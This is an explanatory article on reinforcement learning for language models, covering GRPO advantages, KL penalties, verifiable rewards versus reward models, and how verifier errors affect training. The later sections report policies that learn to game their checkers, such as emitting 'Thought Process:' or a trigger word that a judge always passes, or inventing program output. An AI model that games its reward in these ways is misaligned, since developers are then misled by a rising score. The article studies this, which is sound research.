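# Reward models for usefulness and taste, and why code and proofs are easier to train with reinforcement learning

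## How a language model learns from a reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, apply it late in training, when a model can already write fluent text. Sometimes a program provides the score, or reward. For example, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a test suite shows whether code works. No program can settle whether a letter of condolence is kind or a business plan is worth pursuing, so for such work developers collect human judgments or train a second model to imitate them. A language model needs this second kind of reward to acquire usefulness and taste. Taste here means the ability to tell better work from worse, and to produce the better, where no rule decides which is which. This kind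 of reward is much harder to build than a test suite, but the learning procedure that uses it is nearly the same for a letter as for a proof, and is simple enough to work through by hand.

### From prompt to update

In pretraining, the first stage, an optimizer adjusts a neural network's parameters on a very large amount of text until the network predicts each token (a word or part of a word) well from the tokens before it. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but the continuation may be wrong or useless to the person asking.

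Reinforcement learning treats this model, usually after some further training on example answers, as a *policy*, a rule that gives every possible next action a probability. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) treat each token as an action, and the prompt plus the text written so far as the situation in which the policy acts. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, which training shifts.

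In each round, the training program draws a prompt, such as a maths problem, from a collection. The policy generates several complete attempts, or *rollouts*, which differ because it samples each token at random. Each rollout then receives a score, and the optimizer changes the parameters slightly to make the tokens in high-scoring rollouts more likely and those in low-scoring rollouts less likely. The next round begins with new prompts and the updated policy.

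A model can learn from a reward without being shown a correct solution. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model R1-Zero with a reward that depended on the final answer and a required layout, without constraining the reasoning in between. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of more than five million attempts. This kind of reward gives little information about which parts of a rollout helped, because it arrives once, at the end, and applies equally to every token, including those in a wrong turn that the policy later corrected. It therefore takes many rollouts to separate useful habits from incidental ones.

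### Eight attempts at a maths problem

A raw score is a poor guide to how hard the optimizer should push. Solving an easy problem is no news, while solving one that the policy nearly always fails is worth reinforcing strongly. Training methods therefore work with the *advantage* of a rollout, meaning how much better it did than expected. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets the expectation from a second neural network, often about as large as the policy itself, which has to learn to predict scores. DeepSeek dispensed with that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. There the expectation is simply the average score of the other attempts at the same prompt together with the attempt in question:

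advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If a model attempts one problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean score is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Each correct attempt therefore gets 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Subtracting the mean from every score makes the eight advantages add up to zero.

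For each token in a rollout, the optimizer then computes the parameter change that would make that token more likely and multiplies it by the rollout's advantage. It averages the results and applies that average to the parameters. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the rollout, and a negative one lowers it. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability outside a set range around its old value in a single update, because the scores describe the old policy and become less reliable as the new policy diverges from it.

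The same arithmetic for other outcomes looks like this:

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | no update |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no update | – |

With right-or-wrong scores, the advantage of a correct attempt is the square root of the ratio of wrong attempts to correct ones in its group. A correct attempt therefore carries the most weight when it is the only correct one in the group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that if the policy reached that answer by luck, GRPO reinforces the lucky guess as strongly as it would real reasoning.

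In the top and bottom rows, where all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so the rewards give the model no direction to move in. The formula would divide zero by zero, and in practice the software sets the advantages to zero. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a more general statement in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The reward-driven part of the update for a prompt equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between two average directions, the one that would make the correct attempts likelier and the one that would make the wrong attempts likelier. That difference therefore gets the most weight when half the attempts are correct, and none when all or none of them are.

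Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts is unanimous with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. At a group size of eight, that is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time, and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems with recorded solve rates for a small Llama model, and found that 44% would yield no update at a group size of eight. Larger groups help, but not on the 11% of problems whose recorded solve rate was exactly zero or one. Some training methods generate extra groups and discard the unanimous ones. This avoids wasted updates, but as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) observes, no choice of prompts can create a learning signal on a problem that the policy never solves.

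Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore works only if the policy already succeeds occasionally. It is less clear how far training can extend the policy's abilities. In *DeepSeekMath*, training made the most frequent answer among many samples correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct, which suggests that it mostly made the model more consistent. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that training did raise that chance on recent competition problems, for every number of samples up to 32. The results may differ because DeepSeek started with a model already trained on worked solutions, whereas Yin and colleagues started with one that had only been pretrained and so had more room to improve.

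### Eight drafts of a condolence letter

Suppose the prompt is instead to write a letter to a colleague whose father has died. The policy again writes eight drafts. Some are stiff, one dwells on the writer's own losses, and one mentions something the father used to say. The optimizer could make any of them more likely, but there is no answer key to score them. Giving every competent draft a 1 does not help, because if all eight get the same score, there is no update.

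Suppose a careful reader marks the drafts out of ten and gives them 7, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so the best draft gets an advantage of +1.90, the two fives +0.63 each, the fours 0, the three −0.63 and the two worst −1.26 each. The rest of the process is the same as for the maths problem. GRPO has never required a right-or-wrong score. In *DeepSeekMath*, the scores came from a trained model that rated each attempt.

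The calculation is the same wherever the marks come from, so any source can be used, but the policy also learns that source's biases. If the reader unconsciously gives longer letters higher marks, the policy will learn to write longer letters. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a subtler problem. If all the differences between the marks shrink to a tenth of their size, so that the best draft gets 4.3 and the worst 3.8, the advantages stay exactly the same. So even when the reader barely distinguishes the drafts and the small differences are mostly mood, the policy is pushed toward the drafts that mood favored as strongly as if the differences were large.

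### Two families of reward

Developers fill the gap in one of two ways. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the score from a *verifier*, a procedure that decides whether an attempt is correct, such as an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. It suits tasks whose results a program can score cheaply and with few errors. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the score from a *reward model*, a model that learns from people's comparisons of responses to predict which response they would prefer. Write *x* for a prompt, *y* for a rollout, π for the policy, π₀ for a frozen reference copy, usually the policy as it stood before this training, and E for the average over prompts and rollouts. The two objectives are then:

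RLHF: maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

RLVR: maximize E[ v(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward model's output, which can be any number, and v is the verifier's score. *Tulu 3* (2024), the openly documented training project that introduced the name RLVR, set v to 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, though 1 and 0 are more common. The rest of the formula is identical, and Pan and colleagues likewise conclude that the methods differ mainly in what the reward means and much less in the algorithm. A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's errors. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the verifier replaced the reward model to prevent this, but it limits training to tasks that are easy to verify.

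The second term in each line is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The divergence here is the average of log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)) over responses that the policy now writes. It is zero at the start of training. If the policy comes to give only a tenth of the responses it used to give, in the same relative proportions, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. The penalty is the divergence multiplied by the coefficient β. With β at 0.05, the value for the smaller final *Tulu 3* model, this shift subtracts about 0.12 from the reward, which is 10 for a correct answer.

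When the reward comes from a reward model, the penalty limits over-optimization, in which the policy drifts towards text that the reward model rates highly but people do not. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) added it for this reason in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Over-optimization is less of a concern with a verifier, but drift causes other problems. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, models that moved further from their starting point usually had lower average scores across a broad set of benchmarks, so training on one skill was weakening others.

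Even so, the penalty has been weakened or dropped in practice. DeepSeek set its weight, β, to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero. For R1-Zero it also replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model drifted more than how far. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and Yin and colleagues set β to zero in their runs with both verifiers and reward models. Where the penalty remains, it is the only thing that acts on groups of answers that all receive the same reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated 190 maths problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. On these problems the advantages vanished, and the pull back towards the reference model dominated the update.

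### From chat assistants to reasoning models

Researchers first developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then used it to train models to summarize text. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to instructions of every kind, and people preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed in November. OpenAI (2022) said that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight differences in data collection, and that the assistant often stated falsehoods with confidence partly because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" to train against. Researchers later used verifiers as that source for maths and code. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before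 answering. It solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, while its predecessor GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI did not publish the reward it used, but in January 2025 DeepSeek published its own method, in which training with rule-based rewards alone raised R1-Zero's score on the same exam from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The gains were uneven across tasks. OpenAI's human raters strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some tasks in ordinary prose. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero was limited at writing and open-ended questions, so it trained the finished R1 with both kinds of reward, using rules to score maths, code and logic and reward models to score general requests. It used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it had found that longer training on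 them could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

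## Rate how verifiable the task is

Tasks differ by degree in how verifiable they are, although DeepSeek's use of both kinds of reward suggests two separate kinds of task. A program can check some results almost perfectly, others only after somebody has prepared an answer key, and others hardly at all. Before training a skill, a developer therefore has to ask how good a check is available and what it costs to run.

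### Solving and checking

Many tasks take far more work to solve than to check. Solving a Sudoku can take an hour of trial and error, while checking the result takes 27 quick inspections, one for each row, column and box. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. Another of his examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though any user can quickly check whether it works.

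Checking an answer can also be as hard as producing it, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers by hand means adding them again. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, partly because the checker has to look up every claim before passing the essay, even though one false date is enough to fail it. In Wei's most extreme example, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

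Work done beforehand can make checking much easier. With an answer key, a program can mark a competition problem instantly. Reading someone else's code for errors is tedious, but a test suite that covers enough cases can check it in seconds. Someone has to write the key or the tests only once, and training can then use them on every rollout. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones is enough to check most answers, but someone still has to look up the obscure names.

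An answer key requires a known answer, so it can't be used for an unsolved problem. A proof checker can, because it tests each step against the rules of logic. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) concludes from this that expert reading will not keep up with such arguments, and predicts that more will depend on proofs written in languages such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. The essay also suggests that knowing what people want may remain a human task. A person still has to judge whether a statement was the right one to prove, because a proof checker confirms only that it follows.

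### Verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

- *Objective truth*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- *Fast to verify*: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- *Scalable to verify*: many checks can run at the same time.
- *Low noise*: the score follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
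- *Continuous reward*: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

Speed and scale matter because reinforcement learning requires checking many attempts. A person who spent five minutes checking each of R1-Zero's rollouts would need more than 400,000 hours, or over 200 working years. Noise matters because training also reinforces attempts that a checker passes by mistake.

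A continuous reward helps when every attempt in a group would otherwise get the same score and yield no update. If all eight attempts at a bug fix fail at least one test, a pass-or-fail reward gives them all the same score, but the share of tests passed can still separate attempts that nearly work from those that don't come close. Wei notes that averaging right-or-wrong results over many problems also produces a continuous number. That average is useful for measuring a model, but it doesn't produce an update when all eight attempts at one problem get the same result.

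The problem of fitting eleven hexagons with sides of length one into the smallest possible hexagon has all five properties. A program can check that the pieces fit without overlapping and then measure the outer hexagon, so it can rank any two arrangements even if nobody knows the best one. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems of this kind by proposing solutions, scoring them and building on the best.

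Wei's claim is loose as a law because verifiability has no unit. He supports it historically by noting that most proposed AI benchmarks were easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would have been hard to popularize. If researchers rarely built benchmarks for tasks that are hard to verify, we cannot tell from the record how much more slowly AI improved at them. The mechanism is a better argument, because a fast, accurate check allows more updates, each with more information in it. The uneven gains of o1 and R1-Zero fit that explanation.

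### Repeating the attempt

Wei's five properties describe how answers are checked, but training also needs a supply of attempts. In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, judges a task by how far an AI can practise it. The practice environment must be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. The last condition roughly covers Wei's list, and the first two are additions. Where a task fails these conditions, Karpathy expects models to improve only through imitation, which he considers weaker, or through skills that happen to generalize from other training.

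In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models had improved so much more slowly at operating a computer than at coding and maths, even though it is easy to check whether an item was ordered or a tax return submitted. He argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way every time. A thousand coding agents can each work on an identical copy of the software, but Amazon would detect and block that many agents practising the same checkout on its website.

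Patel says progress is probably also slow because models see much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and because an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. The slow progress therefore does not show how much poor repeatability contributed. Developers can make tasks more repeatable by building copies of common websites and applications for agents to practise on. Patel describes this as labour-intensive for now, but expects it to become easier as AI systems learn to write the copies themselves.

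No such copy exists for building a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun a campaign a thousand times with one speech changed to find out what won it. Current training methods need many such comparisons, and Patel attributes the problem to their need for so much data. If a model could learn as much from one lost case as a lawyer does, repeatability would matter less, but training would still have to wait for the verdict.

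### Six tasks compared

The table shows how six tasks rate on Wei's five properties and Patel's condition. The ratings are rough judgments and depend on the check named beside each task.

| Task, and how to check it | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof: proof checker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Competition maths: answer key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes |
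| Bug fix: test suite | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Operating a computer: whether the job got done | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Partly | On copied sites |
| Short story: human readers | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Dietary advice: health of those who follow it | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Competition maths is slightly less verifiable than formal proof because faulty reasoning can reach the right number. Code checked by a test suite is less verifiable still, because the tests catch only the faults their author thought to test for.

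The short story and the dietary advice fail for different reasons. A model can write a thousand stories to the same prompt in parallel, so only the judging is hard. Readers also agree about stories more than the word "taste" might suggest. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators compared stories from two versions of a small model, and all three preferred the same story in 70.8% of pairs. Any two annotators therefore agreed about 80% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. That is enough agreement to learn from, but a 20% error rate would be very poor for an answer key.

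Dietary advice rates worst because the real test is its effect on people's bodies over years. A developer can improve its rating by changing the check. HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, includes lists of criteria for grading responses. Motwani and colleagues point out that verifying whether a response lists a treatment's side effects is easier than verifying whether a story has a clear plot structure. A model can apply such criteria to any number of responses in seconds. But the score then measures how well the text matches what doctors already believe, which may differ from what the advice does to the person who follows it.

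### Is checking easier in general?

Some researchers hope that people will be able to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, because checking work is easier than doing it. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes that checking is always easier. He argues that the intuition often comes from computational complexity theory, where NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this belief supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

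Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is easy, since a one-line program that prints a word halts. But checking solutions is impossible in general, because no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Several readers replied that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. The person who asked for it can send back anything unclear, or demand a proof that the program halts and check that instead. A similar example from the same discussion is that multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognizing the result as a product of two primes is very hard without factoring it. Including the two primes with the answer removes this difficulty. Reinforcement learning can easily adopt this policy by giving no reward to anything the checker cannot confirm. A proof checker already works this way, so it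 rejects some sound arguments that have missing steps.

Sending work back helps only if the checker can tell that something is unclear. A program may look certain to halt and still run forever because of a hidden trick. In the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, one participant therefore attributed the difficulty to an adversary who searches for cases that fool the checker and perhaps its owner. A policy in training can act as this adversary without any intention to deceive. Over millions of rollouts, the optimizer reinforces whatever scores well, including attempts that score well only because the checker misses their flaws.

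The main reply was that a flaw that is hard to find is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. One AI system could then search another's code for security holes, and people would only have to check its reports. The commenter who argued this had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, whose participants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs, and found that lay readers could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once shown them. Another commenter objected that confirming individual flaws never establishes that none remain. Any collection of examples would also leave out tricks that nobody had recognized. These objections rule out a guarantee, but a check that catches most flaws can still serve as a reward, because it ranks attempts usefully until the policy finds the flaws it misses.

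Jan Leike, who also works on alignment, grants in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that there are exceptions. It is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign one's name than to tell whether a signature is genuine. He thinks the important question is whether the exceptions include the work people want from AI, and he argues that academic research is not one of them.

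Wentworth thinks the exceptions include most ordinary goods. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which explains his disagreement with another alignment researcher, he argues that most things in his house are worse than they could be in ways buyers don't notice. For example, a desk and chair may seem fine but hold the neck at a slightly wrong angle. The soreness comes hours later and its cause isn't obvious, so the maker has little reason to fix the design. Readers answered that telling whether a chair is comfortable is still much easier than building one. They thought Wentworth had argued against the claim that checking is easy, when the claim in dispute was that checking is easier than making.

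For building a reward, the absolute quality and cost of the check matter more than the comparison with solving. Adding 900-digit numbers has no asymmetry when done by hand, yet a computer can score millions of such sums without error. The opposite can happen with fiction. Motwani and colleagues had a small model write several stories to a prompt, compare every pair and pick the overall winner. They defined the gap between checking and producing as

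gap = average quality of the story picked from *N* − average quality of a single story

GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, judged the stories' quality. The gap was positive from *N* = 2 upwards, grew with *N*, and was larger for a model twice the size. Picking at random would give a gap of zero, so the small models could distinguish better stories from worse ones by GPT-5.2's standard. Human readers may not share that standard, and a model that picks stories better than chance can still make too many mistakes to serve as a reliable reward.

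### How much use is open-ended

Motwani and colleagues say that 56.4% of real language-model use involves open-ended generation, such as creative writing, advice and brainstorming. They cite *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), who sorted a sample of ChatGPT messages by topic but had no category for open-ended use. The figure is probably the sum of that study's two largest topics, practical guidance (28.3%) and writing (28.1%).

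Practical guidance and writing both include some tasks that are easier to verify. Practical guidance includes tutoring, which accounts for about 10% of all messages and often concerns questions with definite answers. Writing includes translation, at 4.5%, where a reader of both languages can catch many errors. The two topics' combined share also changes over time. By June 2025, writing had fallen from 36% to 24% of messages and practical guidance stood at 29%, for a total of 53%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Both were still among the three leading uses in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

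All these figures describe ChatGPT accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that such data leave out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and so probably understate business and technical use. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages in the 2025 study, but that count excludes work done through coding agents. The evidence therefore suggests a share of about half for individual ChatGPT use, but the share across all language models could be considerably lower.

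## Why an exact checker trains better than a learned judge

Work that no program can score needs a learned judge, either a reward model or an *LLM judge* (a language model prompted to grade attempts). Learned judges make mistakes, but so do verifiers. An answer key may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, and a test suite may pass a program that fails on untested inputs. Training can still work despite a surprising number of errors if they are random. An error that the policy can find and trigger repeatedly does much more harm, and learned judges are especially prone to such errors.

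### How random errors weaken the reward

The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct attempts that a verifier or judge passes. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts that the verifier or judge passes. A perfect verifier has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, while one that passes half of all attempts at random has 0.5 for both.

Suppose that a share *q* of the attempts at a problem are correct, and that errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt is correct. Correct attempts then score TPR on average and wrong ones score FPR, so the mean score is *q* × TPR + (1 − *q*) × FPR. Subtracting the mean gives the average advantages, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

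correct attempt: TPR − mean = (1 − *q*) × (TPR − FPR)

wrong attempt: FPR − mean = −*q* × (TPR − FPR)

Without errors, these advantages would be 1 − *q* and −*q*. Random errors therefore multiply both by J = TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's index.

If the policy solves a maths problem a quarter of the time, an exact checker gives a mean score of 0.25. A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 raises the mean to 0.375. The average advantage of a correct attempt falls from 0.75 to 0.525, and that of a wrong attempt shrinks from −0.25 to −0.175. Both are now 0.7 times their size under the exact checker, and 0.7 is the verifier's J. The errors also raise the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.484, so after GRPO divides by it, the advantages are about 63% of their size under the exact checker. The update is weaker, but on average it still points in the right direction.

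Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where such training leads. They treat it as a form of natural selection, in which kinds of attempt that score above average become more common. If *p* is the share of wrong attempts, their simplest equation for how it changes is

d*p*/d*t* = −η × (J ÷ σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the scores. J is the only quantity here that can be negative, so its sign decides the outcome. If J is above zero, wrong attempts die out. If it is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is below zero, wrong attempts take over. Above zero, errors affect only the speed. A verifier with a J of 0.5 would need roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

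To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test suites' verdicts at random. They then measured accuracy on 594 other problems, using the true verdicts. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of these.

| J | TPR | FPR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% |
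| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |

With the error rates of the worked example, the model still gained 5.8 points from training, compared with 8.0 without errors. When J was zero it gained almost nothing, and when J was just below zero it lost nearly all its ability. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they support the predicted direction but can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. With a KL penalty, the theory predicts that they would not, because the reward's push and the pull towards the reference model balance at an accuracy that depends on J.

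The two runs with a J of 0.3 ended at different accuracies, possibly in part because σ differed between them. GRPO divides by σ, the spread of the scores, and frequent false positives increase that spread when most attempts are wrong. At the untrained model's accuracy, σ is about 0.44 with only false positives and 0.19 with only false negatives, so the initial push is less than half as strong with only false positives.

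In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found even more tolerance of wrong verdicts on another set of short Python problems. The reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.487 before training and peaked at 0.900 when trained with correct verdicts. It peaked at 0.888 with the verdicts inverted on 5% of groups and at 0.880 with 30%, which preserves about 95% of the gain. Performance dropped to 0.817 with 40% of groups inverted and 0.599 with 50%. In a separate sweep of single runs, with false positives and false negatives drawn independently for each group, the peaks were 0.892 at 5% of each and 0.869 at 30%.

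These figures make noisy verifiers look better than they generally are. The experiment used only 90 validation problems, and a penalty for answers without a code block stayed correct throughout. The model learned from that penalty even when half the groups had inverted verdicts, so part of every gain may be better formatting. Inverting whole groups also does less harm than flipping the verdicts on individual attempts. When Plesner and colleagues flipped only 10% of individual verdicts, the peak was 0.864, below the result for inverting 30% of whole groups.

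Dividing by the standard deviation may again be part of the reason. If all 16 attempts in a group are correct, flipping all of their right-or-wrong scores leaves the scores equal, so there is no update. Flipping only one score gives that correct attempt an advantage of −3.87.

### A trick that always passes

Random errors do limited damage because no behaviour reliably triggers them. In the worked example, a wrong answer passes only a fifth of the time, so wrong answers still earn less reward on average than correct ones. Now suppose that 1% of attempts use a trick that always passes, such as a phrase that the judge takes as a sign of quality. Another 25% are correct, and the other 74% are ordinary wrong answers.

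| | No errors | Random errors | Random errors and the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.383 |
| Advantage of a correct answer | +0.75 | +0.525 | +0.517 |
| Advantage of an ordinary wrong answer | −0.25 | −0.175 | −0.183 |
| Advantage of the trick | – | – | +0.617 |

The trick has the largest advantage, so training reinforces each use of it more strongly than it reinforces a correct answer. But the trick raises the overall false positive rate only from 0.20 to 0.21 and lowers J only from 0.70 to 0.69.

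In a simple model of selection, each behaviour's share grows at a rate equal to its advantage. With these starting numbers, accuracy first climbs from 25% to about 91%, because correct answers displace ordinary wrong ones faster than the trick spreads, and then declines. The trick becomes as common as the correct answer after about four times as long as the climb took, and eventually displaces it almost entirely. The average score rises the whole time, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady progress.

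The trick displaces correct answers in this example because the verifier always passes it but rejects one correct answer in ten. If the verifier passed every correct answer, both would earn the same reward, and the result would depend on which one the policy produced more often at the start. Correct answers would displace a trick that passed only half the time, although the trick could still spread on problems the policy can't solve correctly.

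Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version of this comparison in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained a small Qwen model on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers can be checked exactly, and deliberately added errors to the checking. One faulty verifier passed wrong answers at random, and others passed any answer that contained a certain word.

| Verifier used in training | Accuracy afterwards |
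|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% |
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

Random false positives at a rate of 50% lowered the score by 3.4 points, while always accepting answers that contained a particular word could destroy the skill. The two words, "Certainly" and "python", had different effects because they led the model to write differently. With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly sound working. Soon every attempt passed, so all the attempts in a group got the same reward and learning stalled. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and then invented its output, so training reinforced a way of getting sums wrong.

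To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues averaged the true advantage of all attempts that contained a given phrase. Rewarding phrases that were common at the start and usually accompanied wrong answers led to collapse. Rewarding "reason step by", for example, produced a model that repeated its instructions over and over. Rewarding phrases that accompanied correct answers led to a plateau. Rarer phrases that accompanied wrong answers mostly disappeared and did no harm, since correct answers became common first.

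The policy also has to come across the trick before it can exploit it. A different Qwen model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, and it learned almost as if the verifier had no errors. The original model stopped exploiting the word when it triggered a pass only half the time.

A verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how much its errors will harm training. Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that accepted answers close to the true one, and training plateaued. When they changed it to accept near misses on only one side of the true answer, its initial error rate fell but the results got worse, probably because the verifier now pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

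### Why a learned judge's errors repeat

A learned judge scores every attempt using features that usually go with good answers, such as an orderly layout or a confident opening. If it overrates one of these features, the policy can earn extra reward across thousands of prompts by producing it. An exact checker can also reward a wrong reasoning step that happens to lead to the right number, but that step is harder to reuse because it has to work again on a different problem.

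*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. One repeatable error it describes is that LLM judges can approve a response that consists only of a colon. Single symbols and stock openings with no answer passed 81% of the time on average when one large Llama model was the judge, 15% with GPT-4o and 6% with o1. When researchers trained a policy against a susceptible judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

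Using several judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading LLM judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Rule-based verifiers more often make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers. On MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. An LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. If these errors were all random, they would only make training with the judge slower. But the policy can learn to exploit false positives, while false negatives often just lead it to present correct answers differently.

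Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case of false negatives, using a verifier that rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual, but later. False negatives can still do lasting damage if the verifier rejects every correct answer in a whole subject, because the policy then never gets a reward there.

The division between rules and judges is not absolute. Gupta and Joshi describe a maths reward model that passed only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. Rules do badly when a correct answer can take many forms, and on general-science questions they recognized only 35% to 58% of correct answers. A learned judge can help in such cases. In one maths experiment, having a small model recheck every answer the rule rejected added 2.6 to 2.8 points.

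Plesner and colleagues compared the two sources of reward on Python problems by replacing the program that ran the tests with an LLM judge that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

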